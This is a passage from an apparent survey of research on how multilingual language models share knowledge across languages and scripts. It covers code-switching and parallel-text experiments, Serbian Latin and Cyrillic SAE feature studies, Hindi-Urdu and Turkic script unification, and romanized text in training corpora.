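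These differences are much larger than those Shao and colleagues found outside translation, but the loss of contact between Chinese and English may not explain all of them. Removing half of the Chinese documents probably also changed the mix of topics in the rest, since pages about software or medicine are more likely to contain English terms. Wikipedia also contains such terms. The control accounts for the new documents, but not for this change in the remaining Chinese text.

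Wang and colleagues then added artificial code-switching. Inserting English into the Chinese documents raised accuracy on the two tests from 36.9% to 40.0%. Beyond 300 million inserted tokens the benefit shrank, because by then more than 60% of the sentences had changed and little plain Chinese remained. Inserting Chinese into English documents avoided this problem and worked better. On a wider set of twelve Chinese tests, the results were:

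| Added to the training data | Average accuracy | Chinese perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4% | 41.2 |
| 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese | 43.0% | 29.0 |
| 100 million Chinese tokens as replaced words | 43.1% | 38.5 |
| 2 billion Chinese tokens as replaced words and sentences | 45.7% | 34.1 |

Inserting 100 million code-switched tokens improved accuracy as much as adding twenty times as many tokens of ordinary Chinese, but ordinary Chinese gave clearly better perplexity. Code-switching thus helped the model more with answering questions in Chinese than with predicting Chinese text, perhaps because answering questions draws more on what the model learned from English. Other language models that could already translate generated the inserted text, so the method brought in outside knowledge of which words match across the two languages.

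The advantage remained after fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on translation, the model with inserted text scored 21.8 BLEU from English to Chinese, compared with 18.4 for the model with extra ordinary Chinese. When fine-tuned in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model with inserted text scored 70.8% on the same task in Chinese, compared with 67.3% for the other model.

Replacement in English documents helped more than annotation, and natural annotation with translated sentences was the least useful kind of code-switching. Shao and colleagues found parallel text important, but they measured BLEU, which tests translation, and parallel documents provide examples of translation. Wang and colleagues compared the natural kinds of code-switching by perplexity in Chinese, which gives the model no original to translate. They suggest that a model attends less to the Chinese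 words when the English ones are beside them.

### Different scripts and a return to unmixed text

Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, compared scripts directly. They trained 98-million-parameter models on about 100 million words, divided equally among English, Dutch and Chinese. In one version of the corpus, every document was in a single language. In the other, a language model had translated some of the words in a third of the documents and about half the sentences in another third, producing text such as "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas".

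The test was to find a sentence's translation among 997 candidates, where guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. With documents in random order, the averages over the upper half of the layers were:

| Pair | Unmixed documents | With code-switching |
|---|---|---|
| English–Dutch | 78.5% | 88.8% |
| English–Chinese | 5.4% | 65.5% |
| Dutch–Chinese | 4.5% | 54.5% |

Without code-switching, the model matched English with Dutch fairly well but almost never found the right Chinese sentence. It still ranked Chinese translations better than chance: the correct translation of an English sentence had a median rank of 105 out of 997, while random ordering would give 499. Code-switching seems to have strengthened a rough correspondence between English and Chinese that was already there.

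The inserted words also had to make sense. In a control corpus, Rooryck and colleagues put random foreign words into a third of the documents, and the representations did not align in the same way. This fits what the toy corpus suggests, since random insertions put words from both forms next to each other without giving matching words the same neighbours.

The benefit extended beyond the inserted words. Rooryck and colleagues ranked each word's translation among similar candidates. Compared with models trained on unmixed documents, the median percentile improved by 6.4 points for inserted words and by 4.5 points for words that never appeared in the other language's text. A developer may therefore not need to cover the entire vocabulary.

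Some models trained in stages, first on documents with some words translated, then on documents with some sentences translated, and finally on unmixed documents. Their English–Chinese score was 61.4%, against 5.5% for models that followed the same order without code-switching. The alignment persisted through ten passes over the unmixed documents, so maintaining it did not require constant exposure to code-switched text.

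Better alignment made little difference to the models' overall performance. On a set of language tests, the staged models averaged 46.7 with code-switching and 46.4 without. The difference was statistically significant but disappeared when the documents were in random order. Nearly all these tests stay within one language, so a model has little chance to benefit from shared representations.

### Learning to translate without sharing

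Experiments with cloned languages show that parallel text can teach a model to translate between languages without making it share what it learns across them. Howe and Wingate trained some of their models on passages that appeared twice, in two different clones of English, with a marker before each half, so the second half was completely predictable from the first.

The models learned this quickly. The loss on the second half fell below 0.04 within about 60,000 of the million training steps for any number of clones from two to eight. But for most numbers of clones, the paired passages did not improve performance on ordinary text and sometimes made it slightly worse. When a model with about a billion parameters was trained with two clones, its loss on ordinary text was higher than a single-form model's by 0.15 with few pairs and by 0.24 with many.

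With eight clones, the pairs helped when they made up a large enough share of the data. In the billion-parameter model, the gap stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when pairs made up no more than a quarter of the data, and fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 when they made up at least half. In a 15-million-parameter model with six clones and three-quarters of the data in pairs, adding weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, produced a similar improvement.

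Howe and Wingate don't explain why the number of clones matters. One possibility is that separate translation rules become too many for a model to learn efficiently. Two clones need two rules, one for each direction, while eight need 56. With a shared representation, eight clones would need only 16 rules, eight for converting text into it and eight for converting it back. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of clones had a similar effect in an experiment with no translation.

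In that experiment, Howe and Wingate added a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for giving the same text similar representations in two forms. If $u$ is the representation of a passage in one form, $v$ its match in the other and $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ the candidates including $v$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u,v)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(\cos(u,v_k)/\tau)}$$

To reduce the loss, the model has to make $u$ more similar to $v$ than to the other passages. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss penalises the other passages that are most similar to $u$.

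With 32 candidates, the extra loss closed about 84% of the gap to the single-form model for eight clones and 83% for six, but only 26% for four. It did not help with two clones, where the gap was 0.160 with the loss and 0.154 without it. The gap for two clones fell to 0.126 with 128 candidates and 0.088 with 512. More candidates make the task harder, so the model may have to represent finer details of the text to find the match.

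### Aligning words before pretraining

Mixing languages in text has also done little to link individual facts across languages. Gaber and colleagues replaced words in their English and Arabic text with dictionary translations, varying the fraction of documents changed and the fraction of words replaced in each. The best of their nine settings, which replaced half of the words in 60% of the documents, had a cross-lingual equivalence score (CLeq) of 2.2%, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary English–Arabic model. The other settings scored as low as −1.2%, with no clear pattern, so the difference is probably noise.

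The mixed documents contained none of the invented facts, so that the experiment could test whether seeing the languages mixed in ordinary text would help the model transfer facts it had read in only one language. This left an invented name such as *Neltis* with no direct link to its Arabic spelling. But unfamiliar names cannot fully explain the failure to transfer facts, because the model scored only 1.7% on facts about people with common names.

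Losses that pulled matching English and Arabic passages together did no better, with scores from 0.3% to 2.5%. But the matching was imprecise, because Gaber and colleagues had translations of whole documents, not of individual passages. They divided each pair of documents into the same number of chunks and assumed that chunks in the same position had similar meanings.

*PREALIGN* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) got a very different result by aligning words before pretraining. In the main experiment, a model with about 150 million parameters first trained for about 500 steps with a contrastive loss, which gave matching words similar representations in every layer. It then trained for about 24,000 steps on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of cloned English.

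During pretraining, they also replaced 5% of the input words with their equivalents in the other form. In "He plays the piano well", German *Klavier* might replace "piano". The model then reads *Klavier* when predicting "well", but the word it must predict after "the" is still "piano". This keeps the model from learning to mix languages in its output. With ordinary word replacement, 4.17% of the model's English samples contained cloned tokens, compared with 0.02% when only the input changed.

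To test factual transfer, Li and colleagues put invented facts into the English text and asked about them in the clone. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Training method | Perplexity in the clone | Skill learned in English, tested in the clone | Facts learned in English, tested in the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 21.6 | 74.9% | 26.5% |
| Word replacement only | 19.7 | 76.1% | 30.2% |
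| Early alignment only | 17.1 | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| Early alignment and word replacement | 16.5 | 79.3% | 90.3% |

Word replacement helped somewhat with perplexity and with the skill of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it barely helped with facts. Early alignment made most of the facts available in the clone. With both methods, perplexity was close to the 16.2 of a model trained on 100 times as much cloned text.

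The timing of the contrastive loss mattered. When Li and colleagues applied it throughout pretraining instead of before, accuracy on facts stayed at 26.5%. Applying it afterwards gave 28.4%. A model that starts with matching representations can store each new fact where both forms can use it. If the alignment comes later, the model may already have stored the fact in a way that depends on English tokens. This would explain the result for late alignment, but not why alignment during pretraining had no effect. Li and colleagues suspect that repeated training on a limited list of words harmed the model's general language ability.

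The early alignment weakened at the start of pretraining but did not disappear, and word replacement slowed its decline. Code-switching may therefore preserve a link between forms better than it creates one. The benefit also spread to words outside the training list, as in the experiments of Rooryck and colleagues. Aligning only the most frequent quarter of the words still gave 80.2% on facts.

The baseline is also evidence about data shares, because it combines a dominant form with invented facts. English had 100 times as much data as the clone, yet ordinary joint training left factual accuracy close to guessing. A form's being common does not seem to be enough to make its facts available in a rare form. But Li and colleagues had no model with equal shares for comparison, and a model trained on so little cloned text might also struggle with questions in it.

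Early alignment also worked for real languages, using a table of word translations from GPT-4. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on facts from 49.6% to 71.1% in Chinese and from 45.5% to 72.7% in Arabic. Ordinary joint training also improved with model size, from 26.2% accuracy in Chinese at 150 million parameters to 37.8% at 400 million.

This looks more encouraging than the results of Gaber and colleagues, who found little sharing even at 7 billion parameters. They attribute the difference to the measures, because a larger model can score higher on transferred facts just because it learns more facts in every language, and CLeq corrects for this.

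### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Contact between forms | Languages | Parameters | Measure | Less contact | More contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Natural parallel text | English and a Latin-script language | 1.35B | BLEU | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Natural code-switching | English, Chinese | 1.5B | Chinese perplexity (lower is better) | 66.0 | 40.5 |
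| Rooryck and colleagues | Artificial code-switching | English, Chinese | 98M | Sentence matching | 5.4% | 65.5% |
| Howe and Wingate | Artificial parallel text | Two English clones | About 1B | Excess loss (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Li and colleagues | Artificial word replacement | English and a clone | 150M | Facts (guessing scores 25%) | 26.5% | 30.2% |
| Gaber and colleagues | Artificial word replacement | English, Arabic | 360M | CLeq | 0.9% | 2.2% at best |

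The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Contact between forms improved translation and sentence matching far more than recall of facts. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they found this pattern within one set of models. Word replacement made matching embeddings more similar, lowered perplexity and improved the transfer of a skill, but the models could still recall most facts only in the form in which they had learned them. Rooryck and colleagues did not test invented facts, so their high matching scores don't show that a model could recall a fact in Chinese if it had seen it only in English.

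Script and data share probably explain why Shao and colleagues found so little effect outside translation. Their languages shared an alphabet and had 60 billion tokens each. Wang and colleagues had a hundredth as much data for Chinese, whose script has few anchors to English. Rooryck and colleagues' results for Dutch and Chinese support the role of script, since both languages had similar amounts of data and the same kind of code-switching. But Dutch is also much closer to English in grammar and vocabulary, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of script from that of relatedness.

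"Code-switching" also covers very different texts. In the artificial kind, each inserted word usually means the same as the word it replaces. The natural category used by Shao and colleagues includes forum threads and articles with foreign quotations, where the passages in the two languages may differ in meaning. Such a document shows that both languages can be used to discuss the same topic, but it may never show that two particular words have the same meaning.

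The amount of linking text matters less consistently. Parallel documents restored most of the lost translation ability while making up about 0.3% of a corpus, but replacing half the words in most documents produced no measurable improvement on facts. Model size does not clearly separate the successes from the failures either, since Howe and Wingate found that paired text failed for two clones at both 15 million and about a billion parameters.

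## Evidence from languages written in two scripts

Cloned languages let researchers change one property of the data at a time, but the text is artificial and the models trained on it have been fairly small. Serbian allows a similar comparison with real text and much larger models. *Analysis of the South Slavic Scripts by Run-Length Features* (2015) describes Serbian as the only standard language in Europe currently with complete digraphia.

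The two alphabets convert letter by letter, so *Voda ključa* and *Вода кључа* have the same wording and grammar. If a model represents them differently, the cause must be the alphabets themselves or the text the model has seen in each.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

In *One Language, Two Scripts* (March 2026), Karne used 30 short English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for comparison. Karne translated them into Cyrillic Serbian with Google Translate, then used a program to convert the Serbian to Latin letters. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and compared the active SAE features at three or four layers of each.

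Averaged over all models and layers, the overlap between a sentence and its copy in the other alphabet was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Two sets of equal size with Jaccard overlap $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so 0.58 means that about 73% of the features active in one alphabet were also active in the other. A paraphrase in the same alphabet scored 0.54, so on average rewording a sentence changed the active features slightly more than switching alphabets did.

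The averages hide a large effect of model size:

| Compared with the original sentence | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, other alphabet | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both in Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentence, other alphabet | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, the feature overlap score for the same sentence in two alphabets was only 0.08 higher than for unrelated sentences, so most of the overlap had little to do with meaning. Switching alphabets also changed the features more than rewording did. In the largest model, the gap was 0.44, and rewording had the larger effect.

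The models could have memorised some sentences in both alphabets. Many Serbian websites let readers switch between them, so a web crawler can collect the same article twice. Karne therefore also compared originals in one alphabet with paraphrases in the other, a combination that is unlikely to occur in training data. The overlap was still 0.47, so memorised pairs are unlikely to explain it. However, duplicated articles could have taught the models how the alphabets correspond in general.

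Karne compared the features at each sentence's last token, which is usually a full stop and therefore the same token in both alphabets. The shared token probably raises the scores of related and unrelated pairs alike, so the baseline should account for much of the increase. The scores also describe the model's representation of a whole sentence, and the representations of individual words may differ even when those of the sentences are similar.

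### Features that are active in only one alphabet

Karne's second study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (June 2026), used better material, with 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational texts and travel guides, and paraphrases checked by native speakers. The main tests covered every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and used smaller dictionaries of 16,384 features.

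Changing only the alphabet gave a mean overlap of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for rewording an English sentence and 0.50 for switching between Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. The 0.73 is not directly comparable with the 0.65 in the earlier study because the dictionaries and layers differ. In Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, changing the alphabet gave an overlap of only 0.48, but the other changes gave even less.

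Karne then tested individual features. Another language model had given each feature a short label, such as "Olympic athletes", based on the text that activated it most. Karne selected features whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne counted a miss when one of these features was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

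| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 16 the two alphabets are statistically indistinguishable, but at layer 53 the ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Some misses go the other way, as when a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" was inactive only in Latin-script Serbian on a sentence about infectious diseases.

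Some misses reflect poor labels. When Karne checked 60 of them by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in the sentence in only 58%. In the rest, the feature had responded to something in the English and Russian versions that its label did not describe. The miss rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often the model fails to detect a concept. The poor labels do not undermine the comparison between alphabets, which uses the same features and sentences for both, and the ratios were similar when Karne skipped the selection by label.

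The Cyrillic disadvantage is compatible with the high overlap. Of 100 feature–sentence pairs at layer 53, about 74 are active in Latin and 65 in Cyrillic. If all 65 are among the 74, the overlap is $65/74$, or 0.88. If no pair is missed in both alphabets, only 39 are active in both, and the overlap is 0.39. The same miss rates can therefore occur with a high or low overlap, and we can't tell from the overlap which alphabet has more misses.

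The two measures also cover different features and layers. Overlap includes every active feature, even one that responds to Serbian in general, while the miss rate includes only features selected for content. The 0.73 overlap is an average over all layers. Overlap between the alphabets stays high through most of the model and drops sharply near the output, while the Cyrillic disadvantage is largest at the deepest layer Karne tested for misses.

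Both results suggest that language matters more than alphabet. At layer 53, going from reworded English to Latin-script Serbian adds about 18 percentage points to the miss rate, while switching the Serbian to Cyrillic adds 9. The 18-point figure is probably too high, because Karne selected features that were already active in English and Russian.

Larger models had fewer misses, but the gap between alphabets hardly changed. With labels from the same labelling model throughout, the miss rates at the deepest layers tested were:

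| Parameters | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 49.4% | 58.2% | 8.8 points |
| 12B | 27.9% | 37.3% | 9.4 points |
| 27B | 22.3% | 30.3% | 8.0 points |

Large models may therefore still treat the alphabets unequally, even though overlap rises with model size. When a feature fails to activate on the Cyrillic sentence, the model may still have understood it, since Karne notes that a more general feature may be active instead. But the miss is a problem for anyone who relies on that feature to monitor the model.

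### How much text each alphabet has

Karne's two studies describe the balance between Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets differently. In the first, Karne says that Serbian speakers use both about equally in everyday life. In the second, Karne cites a 2016 estimate from the Serbian internet domain registry of about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic, and suggests that the scarcity of Cyrillic text explains the extra misses. Neither study measures how much of Gemma's training data is in each alphabet or compares models trained on different proportions of the two.

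*FineWeb2* (2025), a large public collection of web text sorted by language and script, gives some indication of what web crawlers find:

| Language | Script | Billions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | Cyrillic | 2.86 |
| Bosnian | Latin | 9.09 |
| Croatian | Latin | 6.61 |
| Uzbek | Cyrillic | 0.54 |
| Uzbek | Latin | 0.69 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 11.17 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 2.73 |

Latin-script Serbian is not among the 80 largest language–script pairs in the collection. If the 70:30 estimate applied here, the collection would have about 6.7 billion words of Latin-script Serbian, as much as it has of Croatian. The most likely explanation is that the language-identification software labelled most of this text as Bosnian or Croatian, which closely resemble Serbian in Latin letters. One sign of this is that the collection has more Bosnian text than Croatian, even though Bosnia and Herzegovina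 has fewer people than Croatia.

Croatian and Bosnian pages should help a model with Latin-script Serbian, because it learns from the text regardless of the language label. The three languages together have 15.7 billion words in Latin script and 2.86 billion in Cyrillic, a ratio of about 85:15. At the token rates Karne measured for Serbian, the ratio is about 83:17 in tokens. These figures describe one public collection, and Gemma's data may differ. Croatian vocabulary also differs somewhat from Serbian. For example, "degrees" is *stupnjeva* in Croatian and *stepeni* in Serbian.

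*New textual corpora for Serbian*, by Škorić and Janković, includes a table of Serbian corpora and their sizes. The largest has about 2.5 billion words, but the table has no column for script, so it doesn't show how much of the text is in Cyrillic and how much is in Latin.

A model can also learn the Cyrillic spelling of a Serbian word from text in related languages. *Вода* means "water" in Russian too, and *FineWeb2* contains 589 billion words of Russian, so this spelling is common in training data. Russian text doesn't help in the same way with *кључа* ("boils"), because Russian has a different verb.

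In *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024), every model also did better at question answering when researchers fine-tuned and tested it in Latin script rather than Cyrillic. The gap was largest for BERTić, a model built for Serbian and closely related languages, which gave the exact correct answer 18.5 percentage points more often in Latin. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the smaller amount of Cyrillic text in pretraining, which affects both what a model learns and how well its vocabulary suits Cyrillic.

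Those two effects are hard to separate. Karne found that differences in token count between the two versions of a sentence explained only about 3% of the variation in their overlap. But Karne used the same tokenizer for all the sentences, so this test can't show whether a vocabulary better suited to Cyrillic would reduce the misses.

Texts in the two alphabets may also differ in content. Cyrillic has official status in Serbia, so it is probably used for a larger share of laws and government pages than of advertising or casual posts. Karne's first study assumes, but does not measure, that the same concepts appear in both alphabets. In the second study, features missed more often in Cyrillic on every topic, with ratios from 1.14 to 1.23, so the gap is not limited to a few topics that Cyrillic text rarely covers.

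Uneven content may be a bigger problem in rarer scripts. In 70% of the 1,868 language–script pairs in *FineWeb2*, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A language could have varied web text in its main script and mostly Bible text in another, which would make the script a strong clue to the topic.

Researchers could test the effect of data share directly by converting different fractions of one Serbian corpus to Cyrillic and training a model on each version. The content would stay the same while each script's share changed. An easier test would repeat Karne's comparison in Uzbek, where *FineWeb2* has a fairly even split of 56% Latin and 44% Cyrillic by word count. If data share causes the Serbian gap, the Uzbek gap should be smaller, though conversion between the Uzbek alphabets is less exact.

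Such comparisons depend on the unit of measurement. The Uzbek Cyrillic text has fewer words than the Uzbek Latin text but takes up more disk space (6.1 gigabytes compared with 4.5), because the standard encoding uses two bytes for a Cyrillic letter and one for most Latin letters. A developer who measured shares in bytes would wrongly conclude that Cyrillic was more common.

### Hindi and Urdu

Hindi and Urdu are largely the same language in everyday speech, but in formal vocabulary Hindi borrows from Sanskrit and Urdu from Persian and Arabic. Both have *kitab* for "book", for example, but formal Hindi often uses *pustak*. Urdu spelling also leaves out most short vowels, so a program cannot convert it to Devanagari letter by letter without guessing. If a model treats Hindi and Urdu differently, the cause could be the script, the vocabulary or the topics of the training texts.

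Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, isolated the effect of written form by training models on three versions of the same text, one in the native scripts, one romanized, and one in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which records pronunciation. All three versions kept the natural imbalance between Hindi and Urdu, with more text in Hindi.

They fine-tuned small models of Hindi and Urdu on a task in one language and tested them in the other. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

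| Task | Native scripts | Romanized | IPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Identifying what a user wants an assistant to do | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

There was almost no transfer between Hindi and Urdu on either task when the texts were in their native scripts, but a lot when they were in IPA. The vocabulary and topics were the same in both cases, so the separate scripts must have been a large part of the barrier. Romanization helped much less. Zhang and colleagues found that the two languages shared the most tokens in IPA and few when romanized. This may be because Urdu spelling usually omits short vowels. Letter-by-letter romanization turns the word for "book" into *kitab* in Hindi but something like *ktab* in Urdu, while a transcription of the pronunciation is the same for both.

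These figures probably overstate typical transfer, since each is the best result across both directions and several training settings. They also measure skills, which transfer more easily than individual facts. An experiment with invented facts in Hindi and Urdu could test whether IPA also helps with facts.

A shared script helped less when models were trained on eight languages and then fine-tuned on examples in all of them. In identifying a user's request, romanization raised the Urdu score from 63.3% to 73.7% in the smallest model, but only from 79.9% to 82.7% in the largest, which had about a billion parameters. The Urdu examples made transfer from Hindi less necessary.

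English also improved in the largest model, from 84.0% to 86.4%, even though romanization leaves English text unchanged. Some of the benefit must come from something other than a link between Hindi and Urdu. One possibility is better use of the vocabulary, which was 100,000 tokens in every version and no longer has to be divided among several scripts when there is only one alphabet. Hindi took about three times as many tokens in Devanagari as in romanized form. The amount of training also differed, since the same words came to 50 billion tokens in native scripts and 33 billion in each of the other versions.

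### Turkic languages in a common alphabet

The Turkic languages are a looser test than the two Serbian alphabets because they are related but distinct languages. They can still show whether writing related words alike helps a model apply what it learns in one language to another. For instance, Turkish *bir* and Kazakh *бір* both mean "one" but share no characters.

*Universal or Language-Family-Specific Script Unification for Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Zhang, 2026; a different Zhang from the Hindi–Urdu experiment) compared two ways of converting Wikipedia text in eleven Turkic languages from Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic scripts into a common Latin form. Uroman is a general romanizer for many languages. Common Turkic Script is an alphabet designed for this family, with the same letter for sounds that correspond across its languages. For example, it writes both the Kazakh vowel *ы* and the matching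 Turkish vowel as *ı*, while uroman writes the Kazakh vowel as *y* and the Turkish one as *i*.

The experiments used fastText, which is similar to word2vec but builds each word's vector from short sequences of letters. In a test of finding the names of people, places and organisations, models using either common form, Common Turkic Script or uroman, scored about 0.82 on average, compared with 0.68 for separate models of each language in its usual script. Kyrgyz improved most, from 0.15 to 0.67 with Common Turkic Script and 0.72 with uroman.

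Besides using a new alphabet, the common-form models learned from labelled examples in all the languages together, while each separate model learned from examples in only one language. Zhang did not train a fastText model on all the languages in their original scripts, which would have shown how much the alphabet contributed.

For a second task, labelling words by part of speech, Zhang fine-tuned CANINE, a larger pretrained model that reads individual characters, on labelled examples from all the languages in their original scripts. It averaged 86.2% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for Common Turkic Script and 85.2% for uroman. This suggests that a model with more pretraining can do as well without a common alphabet, but CANINE differs from fastText in too many ways to isolate the effect of script.

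The best-controlled comparison is between the two common alphabets, Common Turkic Script and uroman, because the models and underlying text were the same. When the labelled examples included no Uyghur, accuracy in Uyghur was 76.7% with Common Turkic Script and 65.3% with uroman. Uyghur words also shared more letter sequences with the other languages' examples in Common Turkic Script. For Azerbaijani and Tatar, which had no labelled training examples of their own, uroman produced more of this overlap and better accuracy (77.2% against 74.4% for Azerbaijani, and 71.6% against 69.7% for Tatar). The choice of common alphabet can therefore affect accuracy a great deal, and neither was best for every language.

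The choice between Common Turkic Script and uroman mattered much less when the training data included labelled Uyghur examples. Adding them to the other languages' examples raised accuracy to 87.3% with Common Turkic Script and 86.1% with uroman. With Common Turkic Script, the other languages' examples no longer helped, since training on the Uyghur examples alone gave 89.1%.

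## Evidence from romanized and transliterated text

Unlike Serbian, Hindi, Urdu and Arabic have no fixed spelling in Latin letters. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, list four spellings of a word for "complete" that Hindi and Urdu share:

| Hindi | Urdu | Spellings in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| संपूर्ण | سمپورن | *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran*, *sumpoorn* |

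All four occur in both languages, so the spelling doesn't show which language the writer is using. In word lists for eleven South Asian languages, native words had an average of 2.8 romanizations.

Spelling can vary even within one message. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, quote a question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy: *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*. The writer uses the English word *month*, drops vowels (*krna* for *karna*), and spells the word for "what" as both *kya* and *ky*.

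Khullar and colleagues sampled WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that about four in five Hindi messages were in Latin letters, compared with 73% of Telugu messages and only 39% of Marathi messages. Arabic speakers call their romanized writing Arabizi. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), survey respondents who defend it mention typing speed, poor support for Arabic, and relatives abroad who cannot read Arabic script. Arabizi also uses digits for some consonants, as in *7abibi* ("my dear"), so even a digit is not always a reliable anchor.

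### What reaches the training data

Romanized text is much scarcer in training corpora than in people's messages. Most chats are private, and filters remove some of the romanized text that is public. Corpus builders usually discard text that a language-identification program cannot identify confidently. On a benchmark of Indian languages, the best programs reached nearly 99% accuracy in native scripts but only about 80% in Latin letters.

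Varied spelling explains much of the difference. The program that scored 80.4% on text romanized by people scored 96.0% on text from a converter that always spelled each word the same way, as in the program's training data. Benton and colleagues raised the F1 score from 74.7% to 88.2% by training identifiers on varied spellings and some real web text.

Filtering affects romanized text differently across languages. MADLAD-400, a large web corpus, has 22.6 million romanized Hindi sentences in its "noisy" version and 1.2 million in its "clean" one. For Bengali, the count falls from 1.3 million to 12,000. Neither version has any romanized Urdu or Marathi. Some of the discarded sentences were probably junk, but the clean version still has about 100 times as much romanized Hindi as romanized Bengali.

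Other language identifiers fail completely on transliterated text. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) converted text in five Slavic languages from Cyrillic to Latin letters, and three of four widely used identifiers scored zero. An identifier may also label the text as another language. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that half of the "Bosnian" in one web corpus was Serbian in Latin script.

Developers can create missing romanized text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus translated from English into 22 Indian languages, with 2.6 trillion tokens in native scripts and 225 billion in Latin letters. Romanized text is about 8% of the total, and ten of the languages have none. Synthetic romanized text could also help balance content between scripts, since people use romanization mainly for informal writing and native scripts for official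 documents.

### Units that respond to one language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for the parts of a model that respond to particular languages. They examined individual neurons and SAE features, which they call units, in four Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each unit, they measured how often it was active in each language and converted these rates into shares $p_\ell$ that add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

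$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log_2 p_\ell$$

A unit equally active in eight languages has an entropy of 3 bits. If Hindi has a 93% share and each of the other seven languages has 1%, the entropy is about 0.56 bits. Verma and colleagues selected low-entropy units as "language-associated", separately for native and romanized versions of the same sentences.

The two sets of units barely overlapped, with Jaccard scores typically below 0.3. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi, which turns *pānī* into *pani*, produced a largely different set. Romanized text also shared almost no units with English. By contrast, shuffling the words of a sentence left many units unchanged, so the units seem to depend more on which tokens appear than on grammar.

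Overlap between native and romanized text remained low even in the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, which could translate romanized text fairly well. However, the romanized text came from a standard conversion program. Such programs write *karanā* where people type *karna* or *krna*, so unfamiliar spelling may explain some of the low overlap.

Verma and colleagues also tested what the neurons do by replacing the activity of some Hindi neurons in the smallest Llama model with its average value on English text. Perplexity rose by only 5% when they did this to neurons associated with both native and romanized Hindi, but the model switched to English when they did it to neurons associated only with native-script Hindi. The script-specific neurons therefore help determine which language the model writes, but this does not show that they store separate facts or concepts.

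### Romanized words on the way to native script

*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examined how models generate output using the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This roughly shows what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. When Llama-2 7B translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, pieces of the romanized word *darwaza* sometimes appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the same word in Devanagari, दरवाज़ा.

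Saji and colleagues found romanized pieces in six of the seven languages they measured, all but Chinese, and mostly in the last six or seven layers. They describe romanization as a bridge between concepts and native script. But in most languages, romanized pieces reached a probability of 10% in at most about 1% of cases for a word's first token, and in up to about 20% for its last. The model has usually chosen the word by its last token, so romanization may have more to do with spelling the word than with choosing it.

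A second experiment gives better evidence of a unified representation. Saji and colleagues used activation patching to replace the hidden states for a word the model was translating, such as "sun", with those for "elephant" from another prompt. The model then tended to write "elephant" in the target language. The result was almost the same whether the "elephant" prompt was in native script or Latin letters. The KL divergence between the resulting probabilities, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was below 0.01. This shows that the model can use the same concept from either script, at least for simple words in translation prompts.

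### Choosing an output script

Even if a model represents a concept the same way in both scripts, it still has to produce its output in one of them. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied how this script is selected in Llama and Aya models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took the average difference between hidden states for native-script and romanized sentences and added it to the model's hidden states during generation. This switched the output script while largely preserving the meaning.

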